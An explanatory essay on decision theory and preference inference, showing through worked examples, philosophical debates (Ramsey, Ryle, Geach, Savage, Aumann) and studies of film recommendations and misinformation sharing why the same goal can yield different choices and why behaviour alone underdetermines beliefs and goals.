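# Why the same goal can produce different behaviour: beliefs, choices and the inference of preferences

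## How goals and beliefs together produce a choice

A person's choice depends on what they want and what they believe each available action will bring about. Decision theory, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies choice, treats wants and beliefs as separate quantities and gives a rule for combining them, so anyone who knows both can predict the action. Economists who study consumers, psychologists who study animals and children, and engineers who build AI systems that learn from people often have to infer the goal from the action instead. This is harder because they rarely see the beliefs, and the same action can serve quite different goals under different beliefs.

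### The choice rule

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to show how much someone values it. "Goal" and "preferences" are looser names for what it describes. A person's beliefs are the probabilities, accurate or not, that they assign to the possible states of the world or results of an action.

Until the early twentieth century, most people who used the word "utility" meant pleasure and the absence of pain, and many writers still use it to mean welfare. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses it for whatever motivates a person, consciously or not, including cravings, moral commitments, terror and the person's image of who they want to be. In this sense, a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades may well be maximising her utility. This is the sense that matters for explaining behaviour, and it does not require people to be selfish.

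The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the person believes each to be. Write a for an action, s for a state of the world, p(s) for the probability the person gives to that state, and u(a, s) for the utility of doing a when s is the case. The rule is then:

choose the action a that maximises Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

For each action, go through the states one by one, multiply the utility of the result by the probability of the state, and add up the products. Then take the action with the largest total. (Where the action itself makes some states more likely, p(s) becomes the probability of s supposing that the person acts that way.)

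The same textbook gives a simple argument for using an average instead of the best or likeliest case, which is that a sensible rule should consider every outcome an action might have and weight each in proportion to its probability. In the textbook's opening example, rising water has trapped ten miners, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a rescuer has enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If she blocks the right one, all ten live; if she blocks the wrong one, all ten die; if she does nothing, one dies. A rescuer who thinks the two shafts equally likely expects to save five miners by blocking either shaft and nine by doing nothing, so she does nothing, although she knows that blocking one of the shafts would save everybody. She should block a shaft only if she is more than 90 per cent sure the miners are in it. A bystander who knows where the miners are and watches her let one drown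 could easily misjudge what she cares about.

The rule can describe a person who never does this arithmetic. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that the rule specifies which acts a person should choose given their beliefs and desires, but not the mental process they use to choose.

### Ana, Ben and Cal

Ana and Ben post on social media and both want likes. Suppose for now that they value every like equally, so utility is the number of likes. Each has a photo that will certainly earn 60 likes, and a joke that will earn 200 if people find it funny and none if they don't.

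Ana gives the joke a 0.5 chance of landing. Her expected number of likes from posting it is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100, which is more than the photo's 60, so she posts the joke. Ben gives it a 0.2 chance, expects 40 likes from it, and posts the photo. If p is the chance a person gives the joke, the two posts tie when 200p = 60, or p = 0.3, and the rule allows either. Above 0.3 the person posts the joke, and below it the photo.

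Cal wants to amuse one friend, who will see whatever he posts, and does not care about likes. He is sure that the joke will make the friend laugh and the photo will not, so he posts the joke. He would do so however he expected other people to react.

A fourth person, a disgruntled employee, runs a company's account and wants it to get as few likes as possible. If this employee shares Ben's belief, the joke is the better choice, because its expected number of likes is 40 rather than 60.

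| Person | Goal | Belief that the joke will land | Expected utility of photo | Expected utility of joke | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | many likes | 0.5 | 60 | 100 | joke |
| Ben | many likes | 0.2 | 60 | 40 | photo |
| Cal | amuse a friend | any | 0 | 1 | joke |
| Employee | few likes | 0.2 | −60 | −40 | joke |

Ana and Ben both want likes but behave differently. Behaviour therefore depends on more than goals, and someone who knows only their goal cannot predict what either will post.

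Ana, Cal and the employee have three different goals, two of them directly opposed, but they all post the same joke. Different pairs of goal and belief can produce the same behaviour, so someone who sees only the joke cannot infer the goal.

Either of these two facts could hold without the other. If everybody gave the joke a 0.5 chance, a person's goal would determine what they post, so we could predict the post from the goal. But Ana and Cal, whose goals differ, would both still post the joke, so we couldn't infer the goal from the post. If instead every pair of goal and belief led to a different post, we could infer the goal from a single post, but we still couldn't predict the post from the goal alone. Learning the person's belief is enough to fix prediction. It also helps with inference but may not be enough, because Ana and Cal both post the joke even when we know that each gives it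 a 0.5 chance.

Choosing the joke rules out the combination of wanting likes and giving the joke less than a 0.3 chance. An observer can draw a conclusion about the goal only by also assuming something about the person's beliefs. The easiest belief to assume is the observer's own. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, suggested that very young children do this: a two-year-old predicts what other people will do from what the child thinks they want and what the child itself believes about the world, while a five-year-old uses what the child thinks the other person believes. Adults can make the two-year-old's mistake. Ana, who thinks the joke has an even chance, might see Ben's photo and decide that he has lost interest in likes.

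Saying that someone "wants likes" also leaves open how much each additional like is worth to them. The eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli observed that the same sum of money has more utility for a poor person than for a rich one, and likes may work the same way. If Ben's utility is the square root of the number of likes, the photo is worth about 7.7 to him and a joke with a 0.5 chance of landing is worth about 7.1. He therefore posts the photo, even though he agrees with Ana about the joke's chances. His switching point has risen from 0.3 to about 0.55. Someone who saw only that he posted the photo couldn't tell whether he was more pessimistic about the joke or had a flatter utility function.

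Some wants depend partly on beliefs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that a person who wants a hammer to hang a picture wants it partly because they believe it will do the job. Ana wants to post the joke and Ben does not, though they agree on how good 200 likes would be. A question meant to isolate people's goals therefore has to be about outcomes rather than what they want to do.

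### Ramsey's way of measuring both

In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey saw that a theory with two hidden quantities needs a way to tell them apart. His essay "Truth and Probability" treats a degree of belief as something that helps to cause action. According to Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Ramsey felt that the idea of partial belief would have no definite meaning unless someone could say, at least in principle, how to measure it. He compared it to a time interval, which also has no precise meaning until we specify how to measure it.

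He proposed measuring both through choices, starting with a single belief. The experimenter picks a proposition whose truth the person does not care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads, and offers either a better prize on heads and a worse one on tails, or the same prizes the other way round. If the person is indifferent between the two offers, their degree of belief in heads must be one half. The experimenter can then use the coin to measure utility. If the person is indifferent between a middling prize for certain and a toss of the coin for the best or the worst prize, the middling prize's utility is exactly halfway between the other two. Repeating this with more prizes builds up a scale of utility, which the experimenter can use to measure any other belief.

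The experimenter would vary the number of likes Ana's photo is sure to earn until, at 100, she no longer minded whether she posted the photo or the joke. The joke could earn 200 likes, so the probability she assigns to that outcome is 100/200, or 0.5. Ben would stop minding at 40 likes, which gives a probability of 0.2. This calculation works only because each additional like is worth the same to them, which is why Ramsey had to determine utilities first.

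The method is ingenious but depends on three demanding conditions. The experimenter must be able to set the choices the person faces, whereas somebody scrolling past Ana's joke sees only one choice. The person must maximise expected utility. And a prize must be worth the same to them however the uncertain matter turns out. Later formal proofs show that without this last assumption, an observer may be unable to identify the goal, however many choices they collect.

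In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, Ramsey moved away from his earlier essay's psychological reading of probability. He instead treated probability as something that has to hold if the expected utility account of how people act is to be consistent. A degree of belief then looks more like one part of a theory that has to fit a person's choices as a whole than like a separate item in the head that can be inspected on its own.

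### The objection to behaviourism

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. In his example, a gardener who expects rain doesn't bother with the watering-can, keeps a coat within reach and plants out extra seedlings.

Peter Geach replied in *Mental Acts* (1957) that nobody can say someone is acting on a given belief without assuming something about what that person wants (the passage is quoted in Place's 1999 chapter on Ryle's behaviourism). Ryle had assumed, without saying so, that the gardener wants the garden to do well. A discontented servant who hoped to ruin it might expect rain just as firmly but behave differently. Geach's other case was Samuel Johnson, who did penance in Uttoxeter marketplace and may have begun by standing bareheaded, waiting for a threatened shower. Johnson would have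 been expecting rain, but only someone who knew he wanted to do penance could have recognised that from his behaviour.

Chisholm (1957), in *Perceiving*, reached a similar result by trying to construct the definition a behaviourist would need. He chose expectation because it seemed the simplest case. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. We can't define this as a bodily state that meeting her would fulfil and failing to meet her would disrupt, because Jones might meet his aunt and take her for someone else. He might also go to the right station believing it to be the bus terminal, and then be surprised to see her. Each repair to the definition has to mention something mental again, such as what Jones takes the woman to be, where he believes he is, whether he is looking for her, or whether he has some stronger desire to attend to. Chisholm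 left open whether a behaviourist definition might work for the simple expectancies of infants and animals.

Geach and Chisholm were writing about belief and expectation, but inferring goals depends on the matching point about desire. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block, 2007) makes that point more clearly and traces the general objection back to the two of them. Suppose that wanting an ice-cream cone is just a disposition to reach for one when it is offered. A person who wants ice cream will reach only if they know that the thing is an ice-cream cone, and not if they think it is a tube of axle grease. They will also hold back if they care more about losing weight. So any definition of a desire in terms of behaviour must also mention beliefs and other desires.

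Experimental psychologists had been filling this gap without much comment. They typically kept their rats well below normal body weight, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) notes, and so could assume the animals were hungry and wanted the food. With that desire held fixed, the psychologists could infer from a rat's behaviour what it had learned. Without that control, the same behaviour would have been much harder to interpret.

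Place did not think the objection refuted Ryle, because physics also has pairs of properties like this. His example was Ohm's law, in which predicting the current in a wire requires both the voltage and the resistance. This seems a fair defence of the idea that beliefs and desires are dispositions, but it does not help anyone infer either one from behaviour. A current of two amperes could come from ten volts across five ohms or twenty volts across ten, so measuring the current alone is not enough to work out the voltage or the resistance.

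If we could freely adjust belief and desire to suit each other, we could make any explanation fit an animal's behaviour. Bennett gives a deliberately silly example, in which an animal screams at an eagle because it hopes to eat the bird and believes that the noise will kill it. He names two constraints that limit such explanations. An animal's beliefs must be connected to what it could have learned from its surroundings through its senses. Its basic wants must also stay fairly constant, apart from changes that follow visible changes in its condition, as when it has just gorged itself. Both constraints apply to Ana to some extent. An observer can look up how well her earlier jokes did and whether she was trying to get likes last month. But her record is only evidence about her belief, since she may have read it optimistically, and human goals are probably less steady than an animal's appetite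 for food.

### What the rule leaves out

Someone with a correct goal and a correct belief may still not take the action that the rule picks out. Ben might hold Ana's belief and prefer the joke, but upload the photo by mistake. He might miscalculate and think that an even chance of 200 likes is worth less than 60 likes. He might post a photo every Friday out of habit, without considering the joke. In each case the observer sees the same photo, and an observer who trusts the rule will conclude that Ben either has a low opinion of the joke or isn't interested in likes.

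Defenders of expected utility can explain some apparent failures by widening what counts as an outcome. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of Emily, who picks a red mug over a blue one fairly arbitrarily and then refuses £1 to swap. Her refusal breaks the rule if her utility depends only on which mug she ends up with, but not if she also minds giving up something she already owns. The wider description is often more accurate, since people do care about such things. But the more freely an observer may add such concerns, the less any choice can count against the theory, and the more goals will fit what the observer saw.

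Weakness of will is a hard case for the rule. Suppose Ben judges that the joke is the better post, all things considered, but loses his nerve and posts the photo. If utility includes whatever moved him, his fear of silence was part of his utility and he followed the rule. If utility means what he would stand by on reflection, he acted against it. The choice of definition hardly matters for predicting Ben's next post. But someone who wants to help him get what he wants has to decide whether the fear is part of his goal or an obstacle to it, and can't tell which just from the fact that he posted the photo.

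## How much beliefs change behaviour: films and likes

Ben's belief that the joke would probably fail reversed his choice, but the numbers in that example were invented, so they don't show how much beliefs change what real people do. To measure that, researchers need beliefs to vary while tastes stay the same. This is hard because the people who expect to enjoy a western are mostly people who like westerns. One team got round the problem by randomising which films a website recommended to each user. Another studied conspiracy theories on social media, where a person can think a story is false and still expect it to be popular.

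### An experiment on MovieLens

MovieLens is a free, non-commercial website, launched in 1997, that predicts how its users would rate films they haven't seen. Users rate the films they have watched, and an algorithm bases its predictions on those ratings. The site doesn't stream films. Its home page opens with a row of eight "top picks", each with a poster and a predicted rating.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, controlled part of this system for about six months in 2021. They approached 4,572 fairly active users, of whom 1,452 enrolled, and their main analysis covers 1,006. For each user, they ranked the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and divided the list into consecutive threes. They randomly assigned one film from each three to a recommendation group, one to an exposure-only group and one to a control group. Each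 user therefore had three groups of 250 films with similar predicted ratings.

Only films in the recommendation group could appear among the top picks. Users received regular surveys about films in the recommendation and exposure-only groups. Control films appeared in neither the top picks nor the surveys, although users could hear about them elsewhere.

This design holds taste fixed, because chance alone decided which group each film was in and a user's tastes are the same for both groups. A love of westerns can make somebody watch more westerns, but across a thousand users it can't make them watch more films from the recommendation group than from the control group.

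A top pick brings a film to the user's attention and also tells them that the site predicts they would like it. The exposure-only group helps separate these two effects. In the choice rule, noticing a film adds an action to the person's options, while learning about it changes the probabilities they use to evaluate that action. A survey question about a film makes the user think of it without revealing the site's prediction. The difference between the exposure-only and control groups therefore estimates the effect of noticing, and the difference between the recommendation and exposure-only groups estimates what the recommendation adds.

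MovieLens does not directly record what people watch, so the researchers used two measures. The looser one counts a film as watched if the user rated it. The stricter one also requires evidence that the viewing was recent, meaning that the user had earlier marked the film as unwatched or gave an approximate date for watching it. The table shows the results from the paper's November 2022 version for films that came up during the experiment and the films matched with them.

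| Group | Watched, stricter measure | Watched, ratings only |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

On the stricter measure, exposure added 0.2 percentage points and recommendation added another 1.8. (The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 points as the gain over the control group, but the regression adds them to the exposure effect.) Out of every thousand films, users watched about 12 in the control group, 14 in the exposure-only group and 32 in the recommendation group. The absolute change is small because nobody watches many of 750 films in six months, but people with the same tastes were more than twice as likely to watch a film if it was in the group the site could recommend.

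How much of this came from noticing depends on the measure. If every rating counts, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation added only slightly more than another 1.1. Aridor and colleagues prefer the stricter measure because a rating may refer to a film the user saw years ago. They are probably right, because people in the survey said whether they had seen each film and rated it if they had, so the ratings would have included old viewings of the films in the survey but not of the control films.

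The extra effect of recommendation is more stable. It was 0.6 to 0.8 points across all 750 films, many of which never came up in the surveys, and 1.2 points on either measure when the researchers compared only films from the surveys. Some of this gain could come from the extra reminder, because a top pick is also shown again at the top of the home page. Ruling this out would require another group of films that appeared on the home page just as often but without a recommendation.

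### How recommendations changed beliefs

The surveys covered ten films at a time and showed only each film's title and poster. If a user hadn't seen the film, they gave the rating they expected to give it and said how certain they were on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to an uncertainty score from 0 to 1. Nobody paid users for accurate answers, but the answers look sensible. On average, expected ratings matched the ratings people gave after watching. The misses were larger where people had said they were less sure, and people were surer about popular films and sequels. (The team has since published a MovieLens Beliefs Dataset for other researchers.)

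An expected rating is a belief about one's own future enjoyment, whereas Ana's and Ben's beliefs were about other people's reactions. The rating a person expects to give depends on what they know about the film and about their own taste, so someone who hates horror will expect to give a horror film a low rating. The goal of watching something enjoyable stays the same from film to film.

In the researchers' model, users maximise expected utility, and each further gain in a film's quality adds less utility, as in Ben's square-root case. Users therefore prefer a film they are sure is fairly good to one that might be wonderful or dreadful. The users' answers fit this model. Among exposure-only films, each extra point of expected rating, on a scale up to five, was associated with an increase in watching of about one percentage point. Moving from the lowest to the highest uncertainty was associated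 with a decrease of 2.3 to 3 percentage points.

These figures compare different films for the same user, so they don't simply reflect some users being keener on cinema than others. But they are correlations, because nobody randomised what users expected. If a friend urges someone to see a film, that person may expect more of it and feel surer about it, but watch it mainly to please the friend. Aridor and colleagues treat it as self-evident that beliefs about quality affect what people watch. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

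The researchers did randomise recommendations to test their effect on beliefs. They asked users about the same film in two successive surveys and compared films that the site had recommended in between with similar films that it hadn't. On average, they detected no effect on users' uncertainty or on the distance between users' expected ratings and the site's predictions. Recommendations made a difference only when users had been unsure to begin with. For the most uncertain users, the estimates imply that uncertainty fell by about 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the expected rating moved about 0.055 points closer to the site's prediction. For users who were already certain, the estimated effects are slightly in the opposite direction.

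These shifts are too small to explain the viewing figures by themselves. If moving uncertainty across its full range changes watching by 3 percentage points, a fall of 0.017 changes it by about 0.05 points. The change in expected rating would add at most about another 0.05. The total is roughly 0.1 points, while recommendation added 1.2 to 1.8.

The measured shifts are probably too small, because the second survey could ask about a film only if the user still hadn't watched it. When a recommendation persuaded someone to watch a film before then, the film dropped out of the survey and any change in belief went unrecorded. The experiment gives strong evidence that recommendations change what people watch, and some evidence that they change what unsure people believe. It doesn't show how much of the extra watching happened because beliefs changed.

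Recommendations also raised the chance that a user would open a film's details page, which has the trailer, synopsis and cast, by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2 per cent. Exposure through the survey had no such effect, perhaps partly because the survey didn't let users click through to the page. Among users who opened a details page, uncertainty fell by 0.055 and expected ratings moved about 0.19 points closer to the site's prediction. These changes are bigger than the direct effects of a recommendation, but users chose which pages to open, so the page itself may not have caused them.

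The latest version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), keeps the main conclusion that informing people matters more than getting them to consider a film. It adds that the effect is particularly strong among less experienced users, as one would expect if they have more to learn.

### Reading taste from viewing records

Films were randomly assigned to two groups, and the site's predicted ratings were nearly identical for both. Users nevertheless watched films from one group at more than twice the rate of films from the other. An observer with only the viewing records would naturally conclude that users liked the more-watched group better, mistaking a difference in what people had noticed and learned for a difference in taste.

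An ordinary streaming service's data are harder to interpret than this experiment's because the service has no control group. It mostly recommends films it already expects people to like, so its records mix the effect of taste with the effect of the recommendation. If it then treats each viewing as fresh evidence of taste, its past recommendations will shape its next ones. Aridor and colleagues suggest that a similar loop may operate among viewers. Users held similar beliefs about similar films and were less uncertain about films that resembled ones they had already watched. Watching one heist film might therefore make someone surer about the next, and surer people watch more. After a year, someone who watched their first heist film because of a poster could have the same viewing record as a devoted fan of the genre.

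The data don't fully support this last story. People may know a lot about heist films because they have always liked them, and the researchers found no sign that recommending a film alone made users more certain about similar ones. Still, the story shows why a long and consistent record is not necessarily good evidence of a strong taste.

The films that people didn't watch are even less informative about their preferences. Users didn't watch almost 99 per cent of the control films, but these all came from the 750 that the site predicted they would like best, so dislike can explain hardly any of these cases. Most of the time the user had not thought of the film, knew too little about it, or had something else to do.

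### Sharing stories for likes

Posting a news story online involves at least two beliefs: whether the story is true, and how other people will react to it. Someone who wants to inform their friends will care mostly about truth, and someone who wants likes will care mostly about the reaction. Ren, Dimant and Schweitzer (2022), in *Beyond belief*, examined how people trade these off, in a pilot study and three preregistered experiments with 4,128 participants. (Researchers preregister an experiment by recording their plans before they collect the data.)

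The participants in these studies mostly knew whether a story was true, although other researchers had suggested that people share misinformation because they aren't paying attention to its accuracy. *Social Motives for Sharing Conspiracy Theories*, an earlier version of the work by Ren, Dimant and Schweitzer, reports that people recognised factual news as more accurate but expected conspiracy theories to bring them greater social value. *Why People Share Conspiracy Theories Even When They Know They Are Untrue*, an article by Ren and Schweitzer for *Psychology Today*, adds that 40 per cent of participants admitted they were willing to share theories they knew to be false.

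Participants expected most conspiracy theories to get more likes and reactions than factual news. They were also more willing to share a conspiracy theory when they expected it to beat the factual story by a large enough margin. The need for a margin suggests that accuracy mattered to them as well. Suppose Ana dislikes posting a falsehood as much as losing 50 likes, and she has a true story that she expects to earn 60. She will post a false story only if she expects it to earn more than 110. She therefore posts the true story if she expects the false one to earn 90 likes, and the false one if she expects it to earn 150, even though she knows which story is false and dislikes spreading it equally in both cases.

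This link between expected engagement and willingness to share is again a correlation, since participants brought their own expectations. Someone who already wants to share a theory may convince themselves that others will like it. Someone whose friends love such theories may expect more likes and also have other reasons to share them.

In one experiment, researchers changed what participants had reason to want by paying some a bonus for posts that would earn likes, others for posts that would earn comments, and others for accurate posts. According to Ren and Schweitzer, nearly half of those paid for engagement shared posts claiming, for example, that the moon landing was fake or that COVID-19 was an engineered bioweapon. When the bonus was for accuracy, nearly everyone shared factual posts, on subjects such as global warming and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

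This experiment varied the participants' goal and left their beliefs alone, whereas the film experiment varied information and held taste fixed. Because the goal was known, as it was for the psychologists' hungry rats, the participants' choices are evidence of their beliefs. The choices suggest that most people could tell the factual posts from the conspiracy theories, and that many expected the conspiracy theories to be more popular. The people who shared factual posts even when they were paid for likes are harder to interpret. They may have thought the factual posts would get more likes, or they may have been unwilling to spread a falsehood for money.

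Ren and colleagues also built a simulated social media platform on which participants shared posts over several rounds and saw how many likes each post got. When the researchers gave conspiracy theories more likes than factual news, the proportion of people sharing conspiracy theories almost doubled within a few rounds. The likes had this effect even when participants knew the theories were false.

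Because the researchers set the number of likes, the likes must have caused the increase in sharing. It is less clear why. The simplest explanation is that people learned which posts were popular, so their beliefs changed while their goal stayed the same. Ben's behaviour would change in the same way if he saw a few jokes succeed and raised his estimate from 0.2 to above 0.3. But repeated likes might also persuade someone that sharing such stories is socially acceptable, or make them want attention more. Ren and colleagues describe the feedback as changing the social value that people attach to sharing misinformation, which could mean a change in beliefs, goals or both. Surveying people before and after each round about how many likes they expect would help to distinguish these possibilities.

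Ren and Schweitzer acknowledge that their simulation differed from real platforms in many ways, and that sharing misinformation on it carried less risk to a person's reputation. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different on a real platform. Attention to popularity also does not always favour false news. In the experiment reported in *How many others have shared this*, 628 Americans used a mock newsfeed on which researchers varied the number of likes and shares displayed on each post. People were more likely to share and like posts with higher numbers. But displaying the numbers increased the sharing of true news relative to false news, compared with a feed that had none.

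### Reading conviction from posts

In these experiments, people shared stories that they knew were false, and small changes in the rewards had a large effect on how many did so. An observer who sees someone share a story about an engineered virus will probably assume that the person believes it. Many people who share such stories no doubt do, but the observer could be wrong about any one of them. The observer could also be wrong to assume that someone who shares only sober news doesn't believe in a conspiracy, because that person may believe in one privately and expect their friends to mock them for mentioning it.

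How to reduce the sharing of misinformation depends on why people share it. Evidence against a false story may help if people share it because they believe it, but those who know it is false and want the likes would learn nothing new from another fact-check. Ren and Schweitzer propose changing the social rewards instead, for example by shutting down bots that like and repost misinformation.

Sisak and Denter (2024) built a theoretical model of news sharing in which false news can spread more often than factual news, whether the motives for sharing concern what is true or people's worldviews. An observer who knew only that false stories were shared more often couldn't tell which motive people had. But the two motives lead to different patterns of sharing, so an observer who could see which people shared which stories might be able to distinguish them.

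## What choices between uncertain options can and cannot reveal

Observing more does not always reveal what someone wants. In a hand of poker, an observer can know every card Alice holds, watch how she plays them, and still not learn what she wants or believes.

Alice and Bob are in the last round of a game of Texas hold'em, and everyone else has folded. Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds the one pair of cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has raised with great confidence. Alice has no money left to raise again, so she can either call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold (give up the pot).

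She might think Bob is very unlikely to hold that exact pair, or she might take his confidence as a sign that he does. She might want to win money. But she might be more interested in Bob than in the money, and think he will be more receptive to her later in the evening if he has just beaten her. In that case she wants to lose as much as she can on this hand.

| Alice's goal | Thinks she has the better hand | Thinks Bob has the better hand |
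|---|---|---|
| Win money | call | fold |
| Lose money to Bob | fold | call |

Suppose the pot holds £300 and calling costs £100. If Alice gives probability p to having the better hand, calling gains her 300p − 100(1 − p) pounds on average, which is positive when p is above 0.25. If she wants money, she calls when p is above 0.25, and if she wants to lose money, she calls when p is below it. Her call therefore leaves two possibilities: she wants money and her p is above 0.25, or she wants to lose money and her p is below 0.25. The observer can rule out the other two combinations of goal and belief, but can't tell from the call which goal or which belief she has.

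Watching her other hands may not help. If she played hard for money all evening, she may like money, or she may think Bob will enjoy a final victory more against a strong opponent. Asking her may not help either, because people have good reasons to hide both their poker strategy and whom they find attractive.

Alice's goal might become clearer if she had more than two actions, but a realistic account would then also need more beliefs and more goals. If she could raise, the observer would have to consider how she expects Bob to respond, and whether she wants some mixture of Bob and money. Richer data therefore need not reveal her goal, though they sometimes can. An experimenter who could offer Alice a plain choice between winning £100 from Bob and losing £100 to him would soon find out which she preferred. Another kind of tie, however, would remain whatever bets an experimenter offered.

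### Trading probability against utility

Take anyone who maximises expected utility, with beliefs p(s) and utilities u(a, s). Choose any other set of beliefs q(s) that gives positive probability to exactly the same states. Then multiply the utility in each state by p(s)/q(s). The new expected utility of an action a is:

Σₛ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(a, s) = Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

The q(s) terms cancel, so every action has the same expected utility as before. The person therefore ranks all actions in the same order, including actions that nobody has yet offered them. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict the same behaviour. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) uses this argument to show that someone who sees only choices can identify the belief and the utility function only jointly, and cannot tell which of infinitely many pairs is right.

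Suppose Dana is betting on tomorrow's weather. One explanation of her bets is that she gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each, and a pound is worth the same to her in both. Another is that she gives rain a probability of 0.8, and a pound is worth 0.625 units of utility to her if it rains and 2.5 if it stays dry, perhaps because she likes to spend money on days out.

| Ticket | Belief 0.5 and 0.5, weights 1 and 1 | Belief 0.8 and 0.2, weights 0.625 and 2.5 |
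|---|---|---|
| £10 if it rains | 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 0.625 × 10 = 5 |
| £8 if it stays dry | 0.5 × 1 × 8 = 4 | 0.2 × 2.5 × 8 = 4 |
| £4.50 either way | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Under both explanations, Dana picks the rain ticket and would refuse to sell it for £4.50. Offering her other tickets would not show which explanation is right, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. In the second explanation her utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of a prize to her depends on which state of the world occurs.

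Dana's bets reveal the product of probability and utility in each state, apart from the choice of scale, and that product is enough to predict her other bets. They also show what she prefers within each state. The weights p(s)/q(s) are all positive, so applying them can't turn a preference for more money on a wet day into a preference for less. The poker tie was different because it involved opposite goals and depended on how few options the observer saw Alice choose between. Dana's bets don't reveal how much she cares about money on wet days compared with dry ones, which matters to anyone who wants to help her. If she gives rain an even chance and values money equally on wet and dry days, she has no reason to shift money from wet days to dry ones. On the other explanation, an extra pound does her four times as much good on a dry day as on a wet one.

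### Why learning does not break the tie

Watching how Dana responds to evidence does not separate the explanations if she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and, for each state, the evidence has the same probability under both explanations.

Suppose dark clouds appear in the morning on 60 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones, and Dana knows this. When she sees clouds, her probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.75 on the first explanation, and from 0.8 to about 0.92 on the second. The weights stay the same, because evidence about the weather doesn't change what she wants. The £10 rain ticket is now worth 7.5 and the £8 dry ticket 2 on the first explanation, and about 5.77 and 1.54 on the second. The rain ticket is worth 3.75 times as much as the dry one on both explanations, so Dana chooses it on both.

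The general proof is short. Let L(s) be the probability of the evidence in state s. Bayes' rule multiplies each p(s) by L(s) and divides by the total P = Σₛ p(s)L(s), so that the results add up to one. For the other belief, the total is Q = Σₛ q(s)L(s). With the weights p(s)/q(s) unchanged, the second explanation's expected utility for any action after the evidence is:

Σₛ [q(s)L(s)/Q] × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(a, s) = (P/Q) × [the first explanation's expected utility after the evidence]

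P/Q is the same positive number for every action, so the order of the actions does not change. An observer could record Dana's bets before and after a hundred forecasts and still not learn whether she was confident of rain at the start. If Dana were convinced that the true chance of rain is 0.5, the observer could tell the two explanations apart, because both would then assign her the same belief and differ only in their weights.

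### Savage's theorem and Aumann's objection

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seems to contradict all this. He started from a person's ranking of "acts", each of which assigns a consequence to every state of the world, such as ten pounds if it rains and nothing otherwise. If the ranking satisfies his postulates, there is a utility function and a set of probabilities for which the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and so is the utility function, apart from its zero point and unit.

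The theorem needs far more data than any observer has. The person must rank every possible act, including ones that nobody could arrange, and there must be infinitely many states. The postulates also restrict how the ranking may vary between states. Savage's third postulate requires that if someone prefers one consequence to another when both are certain, they also prefer it given any event that matters to their choices. His fourth requires that which of two events they would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. These two postulates let the observer infer which event the person thinks is more likely from which one they would rather bet on.

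The probabilities are unique only among explanations in which a prize is worth the same in every state. Dana's bets fit only one belief if the observer assumes equal weights. But her choices are the same under both explanations, so whether they satisfy Savage's postulates doesn't depend on which explanation is correct. The postulates imply that equal weights can describe her choices, but not that equal weights are correct.

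Ramsey's method has the same weakness. Baccelli points out that an event with probability 1/3 could pass Ramsey's swapped-prizes test for probability 1/2 if prizes are worth twice as much to the person when the event happens as when it doesn't. Ramsey rules this out by requiring that the person not care about the event itself, but bets alone cannot confirm that they don't.

The mathematician Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in 1971, in a letter that appeared in print as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). His example was a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops the example by making the husband a surgeon. His wife wants his expert opinion of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to work it out from his bets. He thinks that the operation has an even chance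 of success. What his bets reveal depends on how he would react to her death:

- He might become more cautious, so that his utility for x dollars is x if she lives and √x if she dies. He would then rather bet $100 on a one-in-ten event that can happen only if she lives than on her death, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. With $9 at stake he would rather bet on her death, since 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × 3. This breaks Savage's fourth postulate, so the theorist at least notices that something is wrong.
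- He might give up worldly things and want less money rather than more. A bet on her death would then look worse to him than a bet on something impossible, which breaks the third postulate.
- He might be so devastated that money no longer mattered to him. He would never stake anything on her death, and the theorist would conclude that he thought it impossible. No postulate fails.
- He might carry on but enjoy everything half as much. His bets would be those of someone who values money equally in both cases and gives the operation a 2/3 chance of success. Again no postulate fails, and the theorist would give his wife the wrong answer.

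The last two cases do the most damage to Savage's approach, because nothing in the husband's choices warns the theorist of the mistake.

Savage replied that Aumann had left too much out of his description of the consequences. The husband is choosing between consequences such as "$50 and the operation has failed", not between sums of money. Once the description includes everything he cares about, the value of a consequence no longer depends on the state. But Savage's theorem requires the husband to rank all acts, including one that would now give him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even in the states where it fails. Nobody could offer him that, and it is hard to say what preferring it would mean. Baccelli adds that the new description rules out state-dependent utility altogether, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.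 Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Some decision theorists have instead argued that the problem doesn't matter, because all the explanations predict the same choices between acts. That is a good answer if we only want to predict bets, but it doesn't help the surgeon's wife, who wants to know her chances, or anyone who wants to know how much her husband would value money after her death.

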